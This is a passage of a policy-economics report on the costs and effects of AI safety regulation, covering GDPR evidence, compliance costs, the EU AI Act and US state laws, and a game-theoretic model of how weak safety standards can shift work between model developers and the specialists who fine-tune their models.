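The GDPR is a closer parallel to AI regulation, because it governs software and applies to companies anywhere that process the personal data of EU residents. It took effect on May 25, 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They report that about a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

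The apps that disappeared had few users, but the fall in new apps mattered more because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that, in the long run, users lose 32 percent of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

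A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes the first finding. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to meet a minimum technical version, then began its first large-scale removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

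The Oxford critique seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove existing apps off the market, but is less of a problem for the claim that the law discouraged new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that entry fell by about half in Apple's store too, which Google's purge cannot easily explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged new apps, but how much is less certain, because entry began falling before the law took effect and there was no comparable group of apps that the law didn't cover.

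Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, also found that the monthly number of venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the number in the United States after the GDPR took effect. The relative fall was 34 percent for early-stage deals and about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

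This kind of comparison can exaggerate the loss if money moves from one group to the other. If each region had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would lose 10 percent of its deals but end up with 18 percent fewer than America. A comparison with countries other than the United States also showed a large decline, so moves to America are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

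A later study suggests that uncertainty was part of the cause. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors. The law cost a startup the same whoever funded it, but a local investor could probably judge its effects more easily.

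The French and GDPR studies are good evidence that fixed costs discourage entry and that thresholds discourage growth. Their percentages do not transfer to AI, because the GDPR reached almost every firm that handles personal data, while the American laws on advanced models apply to only a few. An AI specialist resembles an app developer more than Anthropic does. The studies also measure costs but not benefits. Janßen and colleagues say that their estimate leaves out the value of privacy, and a similar study of the medical assistant would leave out the patients whom the safety file protected.

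### Rules that prompt innovation

In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, and that the resulting savings can partly offset, or even exceed, the cost of compliance. This is known as the Porter hypothesis.

The savings a safety rule prompts may cover some of its cost without covering all of it. Suppose that in compiling its $300,000 file, the medical specialist discovers a fault and saves $100,000 a year by fixing it. The firm is still $200,000 worse off. For the rule to pay for itself, the savings would have to exceed $300,000, which would raise the question of why the firm had not already looked for the fault. It may have overlooked the opportunity, or each firm may have been waiting for a competitor to pay for developing a test that all of them could copy.

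The evidence better supports the weaker claim. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found environmental rules can induce innovation in cleaner technologies and generally have small effects on competitiveness. Small effects fall short of the net gain that the stronger claim requires. Studies of labour law are mixed too. Aghion and colleagues mention work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian that found more innovation in US states that gave employees more protection, possibly because workers put more effort into new ideas when an employer cannot threaten to dismiss them.

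Abiri relies on the stronger claim, writing that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" and that investment flows toward regulated markets. But both carmakers also received large subsidies, and venture investment in Europe fell after the GDPR.

Bryan and Teodoridis expect rules about goals to work better than rules about methods. If a law limited how often a medical assistant could give a dangerous dose, specialists would compete to find the cheapest way to meet the limit. If the law instead required a pharmacist to check every answer, specialists would have little reason to make the answers more accurate. A limit on errors is harder to enforce, though, because someone has to measure the errors.

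### What testing costs the largest developers

Safety testing is cheap for a company that trains the largest models. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release costs around $235,000. That was 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory testing, and described the calculation as rough.

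Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, shows that by July 2026 the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Tests have probably become more expensive too, since models can now do much more that needs checking. But even at a hundred times Wilson's figure, they would cost $23.5 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. Tests at $23.5 million would equal 4.7 percent of that final training cost and about half a percent of the $5 billion total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

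Paperwork costs little more. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with the state's RAISE bill, as it stood in June 2025, would take a leading developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and fewer after that. At $100.61 an hour, the wage an official Californian study used for lawyers, the upper figure comes to about $283,000. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no obvious reason to choose a low number, but he got the estimate by asking language models to read the bill.

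Official estimates are not much more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* describes a reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The Commerce Department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Industry groups called that far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 such official estimates in 2018, it found large errors in both directions.

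These figures leave out what a developer loses while it waits. If a rule left 1 percent of Anthropic's computing idle for a quarter, it would waste almost $100 million, more than 400 times Wilson's estimate for testing. Lost sales in the first months after release could cost far more. A law that let evaluators start during training would therefore cost a developer much less than one that made them wait until the model was finished, even if the tests were identical.

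### Small firms and the EU AI Act

A specialist developer has no billion-dollar budget to absorb the cost of complying with safety rules. The EU AI Act places many of its demands on sellers of systems it classes as high-risk. *Red Teaming AI Policy (2025)* cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform puts the cost at €301,200 for a small firm, or €229,444 if the firm uses publicly funded advice and testing centres. These centres reduce the cost by about a quarter without creating a threshold that firms would want to stay below.

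Other estimates are of similar size. *Making digital regulation work* expects the Act's technical standards to cost small and medium-sized firms from about €200,000 a year, and says implementing a single standard can take 6 to 12 months. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, estimates initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a 50-person company and says compliance could consume up to 40 percent of a small firm's profits. It argues for postponing the rules, so its figures may be high. Even the lowest of these sums would be a serious burden for a company with a few million euros in revenue.

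Many startups cannot tell whether they will have to pay. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* summarises a survey of more than 100 EU startups, whose responses implied that at least 33 percent of AI systems might count as high-risk. The European Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent. According to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, the Commission then missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for clarifying the category. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only eight member states had clearly designated the authorities that firms are supposed to consult.

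In a February 2026 survey by the trade association ACT, cited by TechRound, 58 percent of EU and British developers said that regulation had delayed a launch. Average losses from legal uncertainty ranged from €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* covers another recent survey, in which nearly a quarter of respondents had spent more than 30 percent of their budgets on compliance, and 24 percent had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it.

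These answers are weak evidence about the AI Act itself. The first survey includes British firms, which the Act binds only when they serve the EU, and founders who dislike regulation have a reason to report large losses. Most importantly, the Act's main duties are not yet in force. IAPP's *The EU AI Act deadline moved. Vendor questionnaires will not* describes an agreement under which they are set to apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So far, firms have been reacting to the duties they expect and to other laws, including the GDPR.

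Far fewer companies leave than say they might. ITPro also cites the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that between 3.3 and 4.3 percent of venture-backed startups had moved their headquarters, ten times the rate for comparable firms without venture capital. Both groups face European regulation, so the difference suggests that American investors and customers are a large part of why companies leave. Once the Act's duties apply, a study like the one by Jia, Jin and Wagman could separate the Act's effect from founders' other reasons for leaving by comparing investment in high-risk and low-risk AI products within Europe.

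### Do the leading labs want rules that keep rivals out?

A large firm might welcome a fixed cost if it hurts small firms most. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller accuses Amodei of seeking such costs. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a ten-person startup could not comply with a complex framework, and that restrictions on open models would force people who use those models to buy from companies such as Anthropic. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

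The usual reply is that small firms are exempt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 use the same $500 million revenue threshold, and neither is meant to cover small developers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models said they had assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

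Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) objects that exemptions do little for startups that intend to grow, because they must build in compliance from the start or redo the work later. This is a serious problem in the French case, but a minor one when the exemption ends at $500 million in revenue. Rinehart's upper estimate of paperwork costs, about $283,000, is less than 0.06 percent of that revenue, and few companies would turn down growth to save so little. A binding release test with a long wait would give them a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

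Miller's point about open models holds even with the exemption. A ten-person medical software company would not have to test anything itself, but it might build its product on a free model from a large developer. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it, so an open model could fail a test that a similar model kept on the developer's own servers would pass. If the government then blocked the open model's release, the startup would have to pay for a closed model instead, which would help Anthropic. Blocking the release might still be right if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

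None of this depends on Amodei's motives. Whether a company proposes a rule for selfish or sincere reasons, the rule may barely affect competition or may ruin the company's rivals. Evidence about motive is also ambiguous. If safety rules reliably protected the leading labs, most of those labs should be asking for them, but Bores says in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that parts of the industry lobbied against the New York bill he sponsored. The effect on competition is easier to check, because after a rule takes effect, researchers can count how many developers release models near the frontier and how many of those models are open, and can track what customers pay.

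### Do rules hand the lead to China?

The same reasoning applies to countries. Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that data protection may be a prisoner's dilemma between them, with lax rules as the equivalent of rushing. Sacks assumes something similar about AI when he warns about China.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows innovation substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure. He rejects all three claims.

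On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, but Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead and Kimi K3's test results suggest that the lead was still short in mid-2026. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest one reason. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

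A short lead can still be valuable. A country that is always seven months ahead has a lasting advantage, even though rivals soon match each of its models. Small gaps in test scores can also mislead, since a model that scores 97 percent makes three times as many mistakes as one that scores 99 percent. If AI takes over much of AI research, as Amodei expects, the leader might use a few months' advantage to pull further ahead.

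The figures on testing and the GDPR make Abiri's second claim, that well-designed rules need not slow innovation, more convincing for general-purpose developers than for startups. The effect on the race with China also depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows research. A three-month wait before every American release would cut a seven-month lead in products on sale to four months, where it would stay. If a rule instead made American research 10 percent slower while Chinese research continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in about six years. It would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers depend on copying American results, because slowing American research would then slow theirs too. A wait before public release need not affect the armed forces, since, as Wilson points out, government agencies can arrange to use a model earlier.

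In the third part of his argument, on security, Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the means of making biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control. But his first point weakens this one, because if capabilities spread within months, dangerous ones do too. An American rule that kept a hazardous model off the market would protect the public for only about seven months if a Chinese company then released an equally capable one for anyone to download.

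Those months would be worth having if governments and companies used them to repair vulnerable software or prepare medical defences. Some rules also help the country that adopts them whatever China does, so they create no prisoner's dilemma. A requirement to protect models from theft, for example, would make American developers spend more on security but also make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. A rule that slowed American research without such a benefit would fit Sacks's description much better.

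A rule's effect also depends on whether it applies where the developer is based or where the product is used. Bores points out that Wall Street did not move to Delaware after New York imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial firms in 2017 and on other businesses in 2019. But the 2019 law covers any business that holds New Yorkers' data, so firms could not have escaped it by moving. The RAISE Act similarly covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. A large Chinese company that sold its model to New York hospitals would face the same duties as an American one, but those duties would be much harder to enforce if the hospitals downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

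## How a safety standard shifts effort between developers and the firms that build on their models

How firms in the supply chain respond to a safety standard depends partly on how the general-purpose developer and the specialist share the work and the revenue.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this relationship without regulation. A developer and a specialist first agree how to share future revenue. The developer then builds a general base model, and the specialist fine-tunes it, training it further for a particular use. Neither firm necessarily wants the largest possible share. If the specialist's costs are half the developer's, a developer that could dictate terms would take only two-thirds of the revenue, because a larger share would leave the specialist too little incentive to improve the model. When there are many specialists, some improve the base model,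 some free-ride by selling it unchanged, and some stay out.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the same three researchers added a regulator and found that a weak safety standard can turn the developer into the free-rider.

### The model step by step

The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level θ_G for the developer's base model and θ_D for the specialist's finished product. Either can be zero.
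2. The firms agree that the developer will receive a share δ of the revenue.
3. The developer invests and brings the base model to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist invests and brings the finished product to β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms divide the revenue.

Either firm can withdraw instead of investing, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute and revenue is *r* times the final safety level. The profits of the developer (G, for generalist) and the specialist (D, for domain specialist) are:

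U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds, and because that amount is squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. Each additional unit of safety brings the specialist (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). It adds safety until the two are equal, at β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁), so it adds the same amount however safe the base model is. If the standard θ_D is higher than that, the specialist does just enough to meet it, or withdraws if meeting it would lose money, which happens when β₀ is below θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D/c₁).

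The developer can work all this out in advance. Without a standard, every unit of safety it adds to the base model also appears in the finished product. Each unit earns the developer δr at a marginal cost of 2c₀β₀, so its best choice is β₀ = δr/(2c₀). A standard on the specialist gives the developer another option, which is to provide the least safety that meets its own standard and keeps the specialist in the market, and let the specialist make up the difference. The developer picks the more profitable option, or withdraws if neither is profitable.

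### A worked example

Let *r* be 2, let both cost constants be 1, and let the firms split revenue equally. The developer then earns a profit of β₁ − β₀², and the specialist earns β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². Without rules, the developer raises the model's safety to 0.5 and the specialist adds another 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 0.75.

Now a law requires a safety level of 0.8 in the finished product, which is already at 1.0. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to raise safety from 0 to 0.8 alone before it can sell anything. This costs the specialist 0.64 and leaves it a profit of 0.16, which is still better than withdrawing. The developer collects 0.80 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.8.

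The developer couldn't have done this before the law. With a base model at zero, the specialist would have stopped at 0.5, and the developer would have earned only 0.5. The standard guarantees the developer a product at 0.8 however little it contributes.

| Standard | Base model | Finished product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 on the specialist | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
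| 1.1 on the specialist | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the developer | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.55 on the developer, 1.1 on the specialist | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last three rows reach the same level of safety but divide the profit very differently. With a standard of 1.1 on the specialist alone, the developer does just enough to stop the specialist from withdrawing and keeps all the profit. A real specialist with a better alternative would leave. A standard of 0.6 on the developer alone slightly lowers the developer's profit and raises the specialist's. Only the pair of standards leaves both firms better off than they were without rules.

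In this example, a standard that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is set between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by investing as it did before, so nothing changes. The range depends on how the firms share revenue. If the developer receives 20 percent, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.0. If it receives 80 percent, the range widens to between about 0.61 and 1.0, and safety can fall by nearly two-fifths.

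### The general conditions

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs and revenue of this form and any split that gives both firms a share, some standard on the specialist alone will backfire. Such a standard is always lower than the safety level the firms would have reached without regulation, because any product that stays on the market must at least meet the standard. They therefore describe backfiring as an effect of weak regulation.

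Their second theorem is that a pair of safety standards can raise both firms' profits. If the developer's standard is set a small amount ε above its unregulated safety level, and the finished product's standard is set 2ε above its own, each firm has to add ε more safety. The developer's profit then changes by δrε − c₀ε² and the specialist's by (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε², both of which are positive when ε is small.

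In the worked example, each firm gains ε − ε². The gain is largest when ε is 0.5, which corresponds to standards of 1 and 2. Safety is then twice the unregulated level, and each firm earns 1.0. The gain falls to zero at standards of 1.5 and 3, and both firms withdraw if the standards exceed 2 and 4. Firms can therefore gain from substantial regulation under the theorem, not only from token rules.

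Firms might try to keep a standard from backfiring by renegotiating their revenue shares once they know the standard. With the standard of 0.8, a developer that received slightly less than 40 percent of revenue would invest again. Together the firms would earn 1.48 instead of 0.96, enough for the specialist to compensate the developer for its smaller share. But even if the firms always choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, standards between about 0.88 and 1.0 still backfire.

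Laufer and colleagues checked this on a larger scale by solving 49,686 games with different standards and revenue shares. They tried three bargaining rules, under which the firms maximize the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the smaller profit. Some standards backfired under every rule.

### Performance, and several specialists at once

Developers also care about how capable their AI is, so the full economic model gives the AI two attributes, performance and safety, and buyers pay for both. A firm that adds *P* units of performance and *S* units of safety pays aP² + 2kPS + bS². Work on one attribute lowers the cost of improving the other if *k* is negative and raises it if *k* is positive.

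A safety standard can backfire whenever, for each firm, *k* is smaller than all three of √(ab), a × r_S/r_P and b × r_P/r_S, where r_P and r_S are the prices buyers pay for a unit of performance and a unit of safety. Under this condition, both firms would do some work on both performance and safety even without rules. The condition holds whenever the two kinds of work are independent or help each other, and in cases of mild interference.

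The guarantee that some pair of standards benefits both firms also requires that safety work and performance work not help each other too much. If safety work already makes performance much cheaper to improve, the firms have a market incentive to do both, and requiring them to do more may not benefit them.

Laufer and colleagues also solved the game for 105,651 pairs of standards, assuming that the firms split revenue equally and that the two kinds of work don't interact. Some pairs backfired and others raised both firms' profits, but standards on the developer alone never backfired.

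The first version of the paper, from March 2025, describes in more detail how the firms divide the work. With a standard on the specialist alone, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist. With a standard on the developer alone and strong interference between safety and performance work, the developer handled safety and the specialist handled performance.

One simulation has a single developer serving three specialists, which the revised paper describes as firms in healthcare, law and finance. Applying the same standard to all three specialists made all three products less safe. A standard on the developer alone made all three slightly safer. Standards on both the developer and the specialists kept that improvement and also raised the safety of the worst product. In the March version, which used a standard of 1.2 for the specialists, only two of the three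 products became less safe. The researchers chose the numbers in both cases, so the simulations show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

When several firms build on the same base model, a safety standard for one product can make another less safe, an effect that a single-product example misses. If the developer cuts its safety work because the law now requires hospital software firms to do it, a legal software firm that already exceeded the standard will add its usual amount of safety work to a less safe base model. Its product then becomes less safe, even though the law required nothing new of it.

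### The standard as a commitment device

Standards of 1 and 2 would raise each firm's profit from 0.75 to 1.0, but a simple agreement to meet those levels wouldn't hold, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer has brought its model to 1, the specialist earns 1.0 if it goes to 2 as promised, but 1.25 if it stops at 1.5, which leaves the developer with only 0.5. The developer expects this, so it invests 0.5 as before, and both firms again earn 0.75.

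This is a prisoner's dilemma between business partners. A legal standard solves it by acting as a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by attaching a penalty to breaking it. The developer can invest more because the specialist must do so too. Each firm would be willing to pay up to 0.25 for such a rule, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies openly ask for regulation. Here a firm wants to restrain its own supplier or customer, rather than its competitors as in the race models.

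A contract might do the same job as a safety standard. The firms in Laufer and colleagues' model can agree only on a fixed percentage of revenue, but real companies can also write a required error rate into a contract, with a penalty for missing it. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a standard, a court can probably do the same for a contract. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts could lead to different results. The case for a public standard is stronger where contracts are hard to write, for example when a developer serves thousands of small specialists on the same terms, or where people outside the contract are at risk.

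### Fees, rivals and the backfiring result

Tsoy, whose model of competing specialists predicted more safety work than would maximize their joint profit, found that minimum standards did not backfire. They raised safety investment whether they applied to the developer or to the specialists. But strict standards cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper's results to that paper's simplified costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining.

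The timing of the deal could explain much of the difference. In the backfiring model, the firms settle their shares before the developer invests, so a developer that invests less still keeps its full percentage. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work. A specialist offered a poor base model knows how much it will have to spend on the model, so it offers a lower fee.

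This change is enough to stop the standard from backfiring in the worked example. Suppose the firms agree on a flat fee once the base model exists, and the fee splits the remaining gains equally. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from its own improvements, so without a standard it adds 1.0 to a base of 0.5. A standard of 1.8 on the specialist makes the developer work harder and raise the base to 0.6, because a better base reduces the specialist's compliance costs, which increases the fee the developer receives.

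Actual pricing seems closer to Tsoy's order of events. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026), specialists typically pay one fee for fine-tuning, based on how much data they use, and another each time they use the resulting model. A customer that can see a model before paying for it is harder to exploit. A safety standard could more plausibly backfire in a long partnership that fixes revenue shares before the developer builds the models.

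Rival developers would also make it harder. If a second developer still offered a base model at 0.5 on the same terms, the specialist facing the standard of 0.8 would earn 0.75 with that model and 0.16 with the first developer's. It would switch unless switching cost more than the difference of 0.59. Laufer and colleagues leave competition on either side of the market for future work, but it matters a great deal here because hospital software firms can choose among several general-purpose models. Competition gives less protection to a specialist that has spent years building its tests and tools around one model.

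### What the model counts as safety

The backfiring result depends on the specialist being able to supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. A software company can partly do this for wrong doses by checking answers against a drug database. It is much less able to compensate for a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the specialist couldn't fix the problem, it couldn't meet the standard, and a developer that cut its own safety work would lose the customer.

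The finding that a standard on the developer never backfires also depends on the assumption that the specialist adds the same amount of safety to any base. In the earlier example with dollar figures, a rule requiring the developer to screen for medical errors led the specialist to drop its clinical tests, and harm rose. This happened because the screening caught errors that the tests would also have caught, and because the specialist had to run the whole set of tests or none. If the specialist could have cut back gradually, it would have tested somewhat less, but the product would still have become safer.

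Adaptation can also make an AI model less safe. The formal model rules this out by requiring β₁ to be at least β₀, but Laufer and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. If that happens, a standard that applies only to the developer would guarantee little about the safety of the finished product.

Buyers in the model pay more for a safer product. If they didn't, the firms would do no safety work on their own, so a standard could not reduce it. A standard therefore risks backfiring mainly on everyday errors that customers notice and care about. When the danger is to other people, as when a product helps someone make a biological weapon, a weak standard is more likely to have no effect than to do harm.

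The standard can backfire even without perfect enforcement. Suppose the specialist in the worked example can ignore the standard of 0.8 and pay a fine instead. A fine of just over 0.01, less than 2 percent of its unregulated profit, is enough to produce this result, provided the regulator always collects it. The developer brings its model to 0.2, which makes complying slightly cheaper for the specialist than paying the fine. The developer earns 0.76, a little more than before the law, and final safety is again 0.8.

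The model's largest omission is harm to outsiders. It includes the product's safety and the two firms' earnings, but not patients, and both firms may sincerely want regulation but less of it than patients need. If each unit of safety also spared patients harm worth 1, the best standards for everyone together would be 1.5 for the developer and 3 for the specialist. Each firm would then earn 0.75, the same as without rules. If patients had more at stake than that, the best standards would leave the firms earning less than they did without rules, and the firms would have no reason to welcome them.

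Laufer and colleagues used theory because they considered testing each regulatory approach in practice prohibitive. A narrower test looks feasible. If a law set a standard for medical software firms alone, researchers could compare the medical and legal error rates of new general-purpose models before and after it took effect. The law would have backfired if the base models' medical accuracy fell behind their legal accuracy and the finished medical products also got worse. If only the base models fell behind, the law would just have shifted work from the model developers to the medical software firms.

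### Similar effects from rules on openness and competition

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to rules about openness instead of safety. In the paper, the developer chooses how open to make its model, from fully closed to fully public. The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and sets a penalty for models that fall short. Openness makes a model cheaper for specialists to adapt but reduces what the developer can charge for it.

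If the base model is weak, the right combination of threshold and penalty can benefit both firms, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. If the base model is strong, opening it mostly transfers money from the developer to the specialist. When the threshold is too demanding for its penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and both firms lose without any gain in openness. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws.

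So an openness rule can fail because it is too strict, whereas the safety standard failed because it was too weak. A regulator that tightened the rule after every disappointing result would be right about the safety standard but wrong about the openness rule. Qiu and colleagues do not account for the safety risks of open models, so their results cannot settle how open a powerful model should be.

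Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a rival that enters the market later. A specialist gains experience in adapting the first developer's model, which makes it reluctant to switch. The first developer may therefore charge a low fee early on to encourage the specialist to use the model heavily and stay. A law requiring full openness can make the rival's model so easy to adopt that the first developer stops trying to keep the specialist and raises its fee before the rival enters. The specialist then does less to adapt the model, and the public can lose more from this at first than it gains later from easier switching. The problem can disappear if the specialist's experience is just as useful with the rival's model.

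Rules that promote competition among specialists can also shift effort between them and the developer. Qian and colleagues find that policies to increase price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices leave each specialist with less to gain from improving its product, so quality may suffer. In their model, policies that make specialists compete on quality always help consumers, but they reduce the specialists' profits and increase the developer's. A rule requiring medical software firms to publish their error rates could therefore increase a developer's profits, even if the rule applied only to those firms.

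## How current laws divide duties along the supply chain

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak safety standard can backfire when it applies only to the specialist, so it matters whom a law regulates. California and New York regulate developers of general-purpose AI. Colorado mainly regulates firms that use AI to make decisions about people. The EU regulates both developers and specialists, but on different timetables. A draft US federal law would regulate large developers and stop states from setting their own rules on model development.

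| Law | Who must act | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | General-purpose developer | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, information for specialists; risk tests above the threshold | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the specialist | High-risk use, whatever the firm's size | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
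| California SB 53 | General-purpose developer | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | General-purpose developer | Same as California | Same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mainly firms that use automated decisions | Consequential decisions about people | Human review of decisions | $20,000 per violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |
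| Great American AI Act | General-purpose developer | 10²⁶ operations and $50 million revenue; audits above $500 million | Same as California, plus two audits a year | $1 million per violation per day | Draft |

### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for a model and for a product built on it. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

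Developers of free, open models below that level are exempt from the documentation and information duties, so a specialist that builds on one of these models may have to find the model's weaknesses without help.

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a specialist that modifies a model becomes a general-purpose developer itself if the changes take more than a third as much computing as training the original did. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times the threshold in California's law. Hardly any specialist will use that much computing, and one that did would have to document only its own changes.

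It is much easier to take on the duties attached to a high-risk product, because no minimum amount of computing is required. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a firm takes on these duties when it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to recommend drug doses could become legally responsible for the result as if it had built the product.

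These high-risk duties have not started yet. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that would show firms how to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU therefore postponed the duties in June 2026. EUbusiness reported the Council's final approval in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time.

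The delay changes who must act first. General-purpose developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most specialists face only the Act's bans and transparency rules until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the Act works much like a rule on general-purpose developers alone, and such rules never backfired in Laufer and colleagues' simulations.

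### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a report with every new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

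The law makes a large developer's published plan binding but sets no minimum level of safety. This makes a cautious company's promises more credible, but any company also benefits from promising little or wording its promises loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

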